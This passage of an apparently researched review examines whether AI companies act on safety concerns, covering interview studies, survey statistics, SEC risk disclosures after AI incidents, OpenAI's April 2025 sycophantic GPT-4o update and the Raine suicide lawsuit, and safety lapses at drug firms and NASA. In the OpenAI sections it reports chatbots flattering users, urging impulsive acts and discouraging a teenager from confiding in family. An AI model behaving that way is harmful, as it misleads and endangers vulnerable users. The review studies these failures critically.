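Few of these studies are controlled experiments. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Interviews can establish that a manager refused a fix and how the engineer understood the refusal, but not how often managers refuse or whether the product would have been worse if nobody had worried about it. Many interviewees also specialise in responsible AI, so they know the field's problems well but have an interest in describing it as underfunded. About 80 per cent of the studies included Americans, while only nine studies included anyone from Asia.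 The reviewers, most of whom work at Microsoft, say that researchers have neglected generative AI and should study frontier labs separately, since the pace and stakes there may produce different problems.

### Product managers and diffused responsibility

Smith and colleagues measured some of these obstacles in a survey of 303 people in product roles. The most common difficulty, reported by 77 per cent, was that they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Fewer mentioned a lack of resources or tools (46 per cent), training (39 per cent) or incentives (37 per cent).

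Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the firm, because a product manager who builds on another company's model usually cannot find out what data went into it or how its developer tuned it. There is also uncertainty within the firm. Jae, an interviewee (all names are pseudonyms), said that many people launching AI products don't know what to test or how to think about the ways a product could hurt someone.

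Some product managers also assumed that other teams had already checked a product. Peter, another product manager, said he trusted his colleagues to have done so because so many teams had to approve a product before it reached the market. This attitude was more common in large companies with specialised departments. Hiring an ethics team might therefore make some product managers less watchful, though the study did not test this.

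Engineers look to product managers and product managers to their superiors, so nobody addresses a risk if the superiors believe their teams have everything under control. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 25 interviews, mostly with ethics workers at technology companies, describes a senior manager with that belief. Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each product team had its own standards and the company reviewed every launch. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

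Product managers told Smith and colleagues that clear commitment from leaders helps. Arjun said it frees everyone else to mention what worries them. Jack also wanted leaders to tell employees that their performance reviews would depend on it, because otherwise people see only growth and speed in their targets.

The survey results are consistent with this. Smith and colleagues asked whether respondents followed each of eight responsible AI practices, and whether their organisations had committed leaders, stated principles, a policy on generative AI or clear incentives. They estimated *odds ratios*, controlling for firm size and industry. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

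The odds ratios for leadership commitment ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 across the eight practices. Those for stated principles ranged from 1.83 for protecting data privacy to 7.06 for taking training in responsible AI. Those for a policy on generative AI ranged from 2.20 for auditing AI tools to 14.44 for adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. All of these odds ratios were statistically significant.

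The paper's abstract wrongly describes some practices as up to fourteen times more likely, because the figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. If 5 per cent of people at firms without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds of doing it are 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43 per cent, which is a large difference but less than ninefold. The odds ratio overstates the difference more for common practices. If 30 per cent of people at firms without principles had taken the training, an odds ratio of 7.06 would imply 75 per cent at firms with principles, which is two and a half times the share.

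These findings don't prove that committed leaders or written policies cause the practices. The same respondents described both their employers and their own behaviour, and people who care about responsible AI are more likely to know that a policy exists. A company may also introduce a policy and a testing programme together, as Smith and colleagues point out, in which case both follow from an earlier decision.

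The survey also raises some doubts. Only about half the respondents described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. The questions covered what they did when "using gen AI tools", which could mean drafting emails with a chatbot as well as building a product. Google funded the research, but the researchers registered the survey publicly in advance, which makes it harder to change the questions or analysis afterwards to suit the results.

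### Cheap actions and costly ones

About 80 per cent of the respondents reported at least one responsible practice, most commonly protecting data privacy (47 per cent). Thirty-eight per cent asked about a model or its data to understand its limitations, but only 25 per cent audited their AI tools and 14 per cent did adversarial testing.

Smith and colleagues count three of the eight practices as small steps that a product manager can take alone: protecting data privacy, asking about a model or its data, and documenting them. The other five, including audits and adversarial tests, take more staff, money or time. Clear incentives had a statistically significant link to all five, but to only one of the three small steps. Incentives may still affect the other two, since a survey of this size can easily miss a modest effect.

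The division between high-resource and other practices is also imprecise. Training counts as high-resource because an employer has to organise or pay for it, yet 43 per cent of respondents had taken some, making it the most common practice after protecting privacy. A company gives up far less by sending employees on a course than by postponing a product.

Smith and colleagues name delaying a launch as one of the actions that need backing from management. Their survey did not ask whether anyone had done this, so their evidence on launches comes from the interviews. One interviewee, Jae, said that promotions depend heavily on getting products out, so stopping people from launching something without telling them how to proceed leads to disaster.

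### Why urgent work beats important work

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 16 people at 13 companies about what had persuaded their employers to give responsible AI more weight. The researchers' impression was that few companies oppose responsible AI. The interviewees, who all had some insight into how their company set priorities or some control over it, said that responsible AI loses because other demands feel more urgent. For example, a sales target falls due at the end of the quarter, whereas an unfair model may do its damage slowly and to people who never find out why the system turned them down.

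Performance measures make the imbalance worse. Technology companies often organise their work around a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge staff by their contribution to them. Ali and colleagues interviewed James, a doctoral student who had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team wanted the company to slow down some activity on its platform, but had to show that the company would otherwise lose more money than the slowdown would cost. Staff who wanted to keep engagement high did not have to prove that doing so was harmless. James never saw evidence strong enough to meet his team's requirement while he was there.

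An employee at a company with more than 50,000 staff told Wang and colleagues that generative AI had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse". More colleagues now saw why responsible AI mattered, the employee said, but the concern had not gained influence overall because the business side had gained more momentum. This is one person's impression, but it is an unusually direct description of awareness of risk rising without a matching rise in priority.

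Staff who want a team to act on a risk try to make acting seem useful, or at least easy. Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offers to help them make a better product. Wang's interviewees combined statistics with a story about one user's experience, and they added fairness work to changes a team was already making, such as a move to new hardware. They also appealed to the company's reputation and to possible future regulations. One offered to reduce compliance paperwork for teams that cooperated.

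These tactics can get real improvements into products, but they work best when making a product safer also makes it more profitable. A specialist who has spent years promising better products may find it hard to argue for a safety change that reduces profit.

### From an engineer's concern to a launch decision

Suppose an engineer discovers, six weeks before launch, that a tool for ranking job applicants seems to give lower scores to women. (The example is invented, but the difficulties come from the interviews.)

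The engineer first has to show that the problem is real, but the company may not have recorded applicants' gender. Wang and colleagues note that legal limits on collecting or using such information can prevent a firm from measuring unfairness at all. The engineer may also decide that speaking up is too risky. In *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), software engineers said that debts, dependants and medical conditions made them less willing to act on ethical concerns. An engineer in the United States on a work visa might have to leave the country after losing their job.

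If the engineer does speak up, the product manager has to find time and money for a fix. New training data might cost more than is left in the project's budget. The manager may believe that a legal or fairness team has already approved the tool, or may ask how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that engineers often wanted a threshold such as 80 or 85 per cent, but that there was often no clear answer or legal standard to give them.

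The manager might then consult a specialist, but probably late. Product teams often asked for ethical advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it would disrupt the launch. Involving specialists from the start would help, but someone at a large financial firm told Wang and colleagues that this was difficult because thousands of teams there were working on different models, and about 80 per cent of the models never got beyond a trial. A small team of specialists cannot join every project on the chance that it will become a product.

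If the specialist recommends a delay, somebody senior has to support it. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team for delaying someone else's launch. The vice-president had little to gain from doing so. Even a sympathetic executive may change jobs before the decision, because technology companies reorganise often. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. The tool could therefore launch unchanged even if nobody disputed the engineer's finding.

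Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose manager wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching tracking off whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the suggestion because it was too much work. The manager already knew about the risk, so more awareness would hardly have helped. The engineer resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project.

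Another engineer objected to rounding the map coordinates of properties, because the errors could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed a third result, besides yes and no, for properties that were near a boundary and needed further checking. The client said she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

Ethics specialists can face similar risks. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who had to tell teams to cancel a product just before launch, without any protection if they reacted badly. He said people in his job are often not senior enough to make such decisions.

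These cases show that a concern can fail even when it comes with a workable solution, but not how often this happens. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns to report, and heard mostly one side of the disputes. Their 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom they also interviewed, worked on many kinds of software besides AI. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of the others declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements, so the public record may lack some of the most serious disputes.

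### Frimpong's "ethics suppression"

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that exists formally but has little practical effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, the term describes what happens inside a company as competition intensifies. Review periods get shorter, ethics teams can advise but not stop anything, and several departments share a responsibility that none of them fully holds. This can happen without anyone being hostile to ethics. Frimpong reports signs of the pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which are all much closer to the frontier than the typical firm in the interview studies.

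The idea is useful, but the study cannot establish that competition causes the pattern. Frimpong worked alone and used only public material, such as company principles, executives' statements and press reports, without interviews or internal records. He also chose companies that already had both strong competitive pressure and a documented controversy. A fair test would include companies under little pressure, to see whether their ethics teams had more influence. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, but still treated Microsoft as support for his account because it faced the same pressures. The difference might equally mean that Microsoft's established review procedures worked.

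### Concerns that did change a product

Companies sometimes act on the concerns staff raise. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. The company investigated thoroughly and traced it to a data entry mistake. There had recently been several well-publicised crane accidents, and everyone was anxious for the simulations to be right. This kind of request is among the easiest to grant, because the engineer was asking the company to make its product work as intended.

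A machine learning researcher achieved a larger change. His project was to identify people from their faces, and he worried that others would use it for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to work on verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Part of his argument was that the team had too few staff for the harder task. His worry about harm led to the change, but the change also saved the company work, so we can't tell from this case whether his managers would have agreed if it had required extra work or money.

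Widder and colleagues describe an engineer who worked on hospital software and thought that rushing out an update would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it, and accused the manager of risking lives for "a pile of money sitting on the table". Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. They do not report what management finally decided, but the engineer's refusal at least interrupted a launch that the company had a financial reason to hurry.

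Less dramatic methods can also work. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that they had good experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage, because their suggestions could then influence the product's direction. At a social media company, one of Wang's interviewees persuaded teams to delay deployment by a fixed number of weeks, during which the teams had to show they were working on fairness. Teams accepted these "time-boxes" because they knew when the delay would end.

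Of these cases, the time-boxes come closest to a costly action that a company takes routinely, since each one delays a product that the team considers ready. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the requirement that the team demonstrate effort is difficult to enforce, and the team may launch when the time is up even if the product is still unfair.

Success also depends on how much of the business a concern calls into question. Widder and colleagues found that companies will often fix a bug willingly but may resist changing a feature they wanted, and are even harder to persuade when the objection is to the whole product. One engineer worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, a company that makes short-term loans, often at very high interest. He didn't object to his own work, but he thought the company's whole business was wrong. Raising that would have meant asking the founders to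 close the company, and he expected them to tell him to leave.

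## Do companies change after their AI causes public harm?

When newspapers report that a company's AI has harmed someone, its managers can no longer treat the risk as hypothetical. An *AI incident* (an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm) should therefore draw more attention to the risk than any engineer's warning. If firms do little even then, awareness alone probably can't achieve much. Researchers have compared incidents with company filings at hundreds of firms, most of them outside the frontier labs. Evidence about product changes is more direct, but it comes from a handful of cases, including two well-documented ones at OpenAI.

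### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their *material* risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. Companies can be liable for misleading statements, so they have reason to take the filings seriously. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to check whether companies disclosed a kind of harm before it happened, and whether they did so afterwards.

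The researchers took 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases, which rely on media coverage. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. A language model, which they checked against a human coder, sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. For each incident, they checked whether the company's filings in force when it began disclosed that type of risk, and whether its next annual or quarterly filing did. They could do this for only 1,901 incidents, mainly because most of the others involved no company registered with the SEC.

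Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in either filing.

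| | Risk type disclosed before | Risk type not disclosed before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed at the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) | 944 (49.7%) |
| Not disclosed at the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) | 957 (50.3%) |
| Total | 852 (44.8%) | 1,049 (55.2%) | 1,901 (100%) |

The most useful incidents here are the 1,049 involving a type of risk the company had not yet disclosed, because the company had something new to tell investors. It disclosed the risk after 99 of them, or 9.4 per cent. In 23 of those 99 cases the company reported the incident itself, so the incident clearly prompted the disclosure. The other 76 are harder to interpret, because 63 of the 99 incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding AI risks to their filings generally. Some of the new disclosures would probably have appeared anyway. Between 2 and 9 per cent of the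 1,049 incidents therefore prompted a new disclosure.

Companies that had already disclosed the risk rarely wrote anything more specific after it materialised. In 746 of those 845 cases, they left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 of all 1,901 incidents (about 1 per cent, and a different 23 from those mentioned earlier) led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved. Tesla made one such revision in July 2022 after a fatal crash, adding a mention of its Full Self-Driving feature. Meta, by contrast, added AI agents to its list of possible risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

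Companies disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67 per cent of *system failures*, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Companies list more technical risks, but that does not fully explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29 per cent of the harms to society matched an earlier disclosure by chance, compared with 1 per cent in the real data.

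Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is money. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop using the product, but no particular person has a claim when the public is misinformed. The disclosure rate for discrimination and privacy incidents, a little under half, fits this explanation fairly well. Fraud also fits, although one might expect it to worry investors. Companies had disclosed no matching risk for 42 per cent of fraud incidents, and in most of these someone other than the company had misused the system and the victims bore the loss.

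The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies expanded their disclosures at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests that they were reacting more to general concern about AI than to their own incidents. Disclosure of harms to society hardly improved, and companies still left out 96 per cent of them from 2024 onwards.

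In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test by searching each company's filings from the 12 months after an incident for mention of the incident or a resulting legal case. Of 307 incidents at 21 companies, they could identify four in the filings, along with legal consequences of three more. Extending the search to 24 months made no difference, so slow reporting doesn't explain the result. In 278 cases, the filings mentioned the same technology or the same harm in general terms, but they mentioned both in only 84.

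The seven exceptions mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. The seven included none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often, but seven cases are far too few to rule out that they do.

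### Why more disclosure may not mean more caution

The share of US public companies that mentioned AI as a risk in their annual reports rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), which searched more than 30,000 reports. The researchers then read the relevant sentences from 50 companies. On average, a company devoted 11 sentences to legal risks (such as the cost of complying with new rules), eight to competitive risks, and five to a wider category that included discrimination, misinformation, misuse and technical failure.

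The competitive risks included falling behind in AI and adopting it too slowly. A company that adds such a warning to its annual report has become more aware of "AI risk", but this kind of risk is a reason to speed up. None of the 50 companies, which included Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, mentioned dangerous capabilities of AI systems.

Filings are also a poor guide to what engineers do, because a company can add a paragraph about chatbots without changing its chatbot, or fix the chatbot without updating its filing. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in cybersecurity. Companies' disclosures used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began listing cyber risks regardless of their exposure.

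Also, an incident can ruin someone's life and still be too small to interest investors in a company as large as Amazon or Apple, which rarely disclosed the relevant risks. The share of incidents after which a company made its product safer could therefore be much higher or lower than 9 per cent.

The filings are least informative about the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were not filing these reports, so the study by Allmendinger and colleagues leaves out their incidents, including any break-outs by their AI agents. OpenAI's omission matters, though, because the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Learning how OpenAI reacts to public harm therefore requires looking at its products.

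### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more *sycophantic*. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Some OpenAI testers noticed a problem with a new version of ChatGPT before its launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version felt off and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. But in a trial with a small number of users, people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had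 no sycophancy test in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave the trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the version.

Users began mocking the update almost immediately. Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Public complaints led OpenAI to reverse the update in three days, which the testers' objections had not done. No lawsuit or regulator had to force the change, and OpenAI acted before anyone had established that this particular update had injured a user.

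The withdrawal was fast partly because many users disliked the new version and the company had an older one ready. OpenAI went back only as far as the March version, even though Altman's own post that weekend had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The company therefore withdrew the update that was embarrassing it but left the earlier sycophancy in place for the time being.

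OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials went well. The second promise would let a tester's judgement override a commercially attractive result, so it would be a real shift in safety priority if OpenAI held back a popular update because of it.

### Teenagers and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from confiding in his family.

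People at OpenAI had known about this kind of danger for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how an earlier model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2024 OpenAI and MIT studied ChatGPT's emotional effects and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to look for users in trouble.

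Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems classed 377 of Raine's messages as self-harm content. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. If both reports are right, software was labelling the messages but nobody at OpenAI had the job of looking at them, so the company had information about a risk without paying attention to it.

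The family's lawyers accuse OpenAI of weakening its self-harm safeguards to keep people engaged. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) describes the changes they cite in the company's guidelines for its models. In July 2022, the guidelines called for a refusal when a user raised self-harm. By the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, the model was instead not to "change or quit the conversation", though it was still forbidden to encourage self-harm. OpenAI may also have made the change out of concern for users, since breaking off a conversation with a suicidal person could itself do harm.

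The suit also alleges that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible (Los Angeles Times, 2025). One of the lawyers told Ostrovsky that OpenAI spent a week on testing instead of months. OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment, and these remain allegations.

OpenAI made some improvements before the lawsuit. In an earlier post, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In June, the head of its safety systems told staff about work to protect vulnerable users. In August, before the family sued, it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. Embarrassment over the April update and the worrying emails users had been sending Altman since March probably did more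 than the lawsuit to start this work.

After the lawsuit, OpenAI moved faster and concentrated more on teenagers. On 26 August, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month, while noting that the work was already under way. In mid-September, OpenAI committed in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) to putting teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. The parental controls were available to all users on 29 September, about five weeks after the lawsuit, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

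Parental controls were among the family's demands, along with mandatory age checks and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. The match and the timing suggest that the lawsuit and its publicity had an effect. But the government was also taking an interest. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* reported that in September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded information from seven chatbot developers about their testing and safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each pressure contributed.

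OpenAI seems to have responded less to other companies' trouble than to its own. Character.AI, another chatbot company that people have blamed for teenage suicides, introduced similar parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI could have copied them then, before it faced a lawsuit itself.

The changes appear to have made ChatGPT safer. The Decoder reported that the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77 to 91 per cent after an update in October 2025. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over long conversations like Raine's.

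OpenAI kept working on this weakness. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes updates for spotting danger that emerges gradually. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a year after the lawsuit was filed and while it was still going on, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI also says that a court has coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. The safety work has continued past the first wave of publicity, but the legal pressure has continued too, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have kept going without it.

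There is some evidence that the safer model made ChatGPT less appealing to users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI kept the safer model, but the same month Altman announced that the serious mental health problems were under control and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

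### Which harms get a response

Companies usually say little in public after an AI incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which began tagging companies' responses in 2023. Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and only five reports contained an official statement that the system's developer or user had volunteered. Most of the tagged reports contained something else, such as a comment a journalist had obtained or a reaction from parents or politicians. In the five official statements, the companies said they intended to learn from what had happened but did not say what they would do differently. A firm can fix a product without making a statement, so these findings show more about openness than about repairs.

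Richards and colleagues also compared similar incidents to see what made a response more likely. When a regulator had authority over the harm, large technology companies had to engage with it. Otherwise, their responses to harmed users were mostly superficial. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but when its AI later harmed another organisation, it began an official investigation within a month. This is only one pair of incidents, at least seven years apart, and the difference may reflect changes at Microsoft as much as the status of the victim.

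Some of the largest changes followed injuries, court cases or financial losses. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a judge approved its $650 million settlement of a privacy case. Allmendinger and colleagues, who mention both cases, attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to the companies' own disclosures. Police in Detroit, who use face recognition but do not sell it, tightened their safeguards after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Zillow closed its home-buying business because of its own losses, without outside pressure.

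Companies can avoid responsibility more easily when several of them share it. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies when a product that another business had built on their language model caused harm. They did find responses to similar harms when one company had both developed and released the chatbot. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated anonymous deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people) that showed their classmates nude, parents, police and legislators all reacted, partly because the victims had no company to hold to account.

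A company is most likely to change a product when its customers can see the fault, an identifiable victim can sue, a regulator can act, or the company itself loses money. It is much less likely to respond to harm that is spread across the public, even if the total harm is large. Learning from past harm is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because it requires that the harm has already happened and that victims can still complain.

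## How long does attention to safety last once innovation resumes?

Even when an accident makes a company more careful, the caution may not last. AI companies haven't been selling their products long enough to show how quickly it fades, but drug companies, airlines, mines and NASA have decades of accident records. Some studies of these industries track attention to safety over time, while others test how money, competition or publicity affects it.

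### Drug companies after a serious error

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) covers every firm that introduced a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 firms, 48 had a serious error during the period, according to *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016). A serious error could lead the company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, or the FDA to refuse approval or require a new boxed warning on the label.

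The researchers measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug testing and by scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more testing. Their caution then weakened, and they turned to other activities that led to new errors. Polidoro said that not one data point in the sample supported the idea that a firm can be equally good at innovation and safety at the same time. The study covers only eight years, so the researchers could detect the decline in caution only if it began within a few years of an error.

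"Forgetting" may be only part of the explanation. If the FDA has just refused a drug, the company may need more trials to get it approved, and testing will fall again when those trials end. Patent applications could also drop because the company has lost income that would have funded research. The pattern still shows firms giving up some innovation after an alarm.

AI firms would behave the same way only if safety work and new products competed for the same scarce resources, as they do for computing power at frontier labs. A safety alarm would also have to hurt the firm about as much as a withdrawn or refused drug hurts its maker, and most AI incidents so far have done far less damage to the firms involved.

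### Why the caution fades

Polidoro described how attention to safety fades after an accident in *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons* (UT Austin News, 2016). Politicians, regulators and journalists keep up the pressure for a while, then move on to other problems. Within the organisation, a long period without failures makes people feel safe, and they start to accept what used to worry them. Managers go back to launching products, increasing sales and cutting costs. Some employees who remember the accident leave, and new executives take over.

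Attention to safety can fade without anyone deciding that safety matters less. In Ocasio's terms, the accident put safety on the agenda of every important meeting, and the next launch gradually takes its place. Where promotions depend on releasing products, ambitious staff have a reason to shift their attention to the launch too.

A run of successful releases also creates *innovation momentum*, the plans, budgets and expectations that later safety concerns must overcome. Suppose that, after ten launches without trouble, a safety engineer asks to delay the next one by six weeks. The company has already announced the date and spent the marketing budget, and her colleagues can point to ten launches for which the existing checks seemed to be enough.

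A company can forget an accident after it reorganises, even if individual employees still know what happened, because reorganising changes who talks to whom. Repairs can also make people complacent. In The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016), Polidoro said that the effort to correct a problem "can leave a false sense of security".

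Liu and Triantis simulated this account in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. Attention to safety rises after each error and then erodes in proportion to how much is left. If it eroded by 4 per cent a month (an invented figure), 61 per cent would remain after one year and 23 per cent after three. Knowledge of how to avoid errors lags behind attention, so a firm can stay fairly safe for some time after it stops concentrating on safety, and its good record during that time would make the loss of attention look harmless.

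The simulation uses no new data, so we cannot use it to estimate how fast real firms forget. But Liu and Triantis cite a 2010 study of orbital launches by Madsen and Desai, who found that what organisations learn from failure fades more slowly than what they learn from success. The lessons of a bad accident may therefore last longer in a firm than those of years of smooth operation, though they fade too.

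In 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A federal safety board told BP to concentrate on safety. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 more, and Polidoro notes that courts ruling on that accident pointed to cost-cutting despite the risks.

### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven, because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too.

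The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia inquiry, later compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents in *System Effects*. She calls it *normalisation of deviance* when people come to accept a fault that their own standards had originally ruled out. NASA's engineers did not expect the O-rings to erode. When they did, the shuttle still came back safely, and the next flight often had less damage or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. When the damage kept recurring, they took this as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each decision to fly then became a precedent for the next.

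The O-ring and foam problems were well known at NASA, but people had stopped regarding them as dangerous, so a lack of awareness in the ordinary sense did not cause the accidents. NASA did ground the shuttle for clearly life-threatening problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It would not give up time and money to fully investigate a doubtful problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

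Schedules made this worse because NASA needed to meet its launch dates to secure money from Congress each year. It declared the shuttle "operational" after only four test flights, and it cut its safety staff while increasing the number of launches. By the time of the Challenger accident, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, which gave managers confidence that the system worked.

After Challenger, NASA made extensive changes. It reviewed every critical component, built a database of faults and let engineers take part in the whole pre-launch review. Astronauts joined management and signed the final authorisation to fly. NASA also promised to put safety ahead of the schedule and created a new safety office at its headquarters. But the office did not get the direct authority over all safety work that the official inquiry had recommended. The safety staff at each NASA centre reported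 to that centre's director, and their funding came from the activities they were supposed to check.

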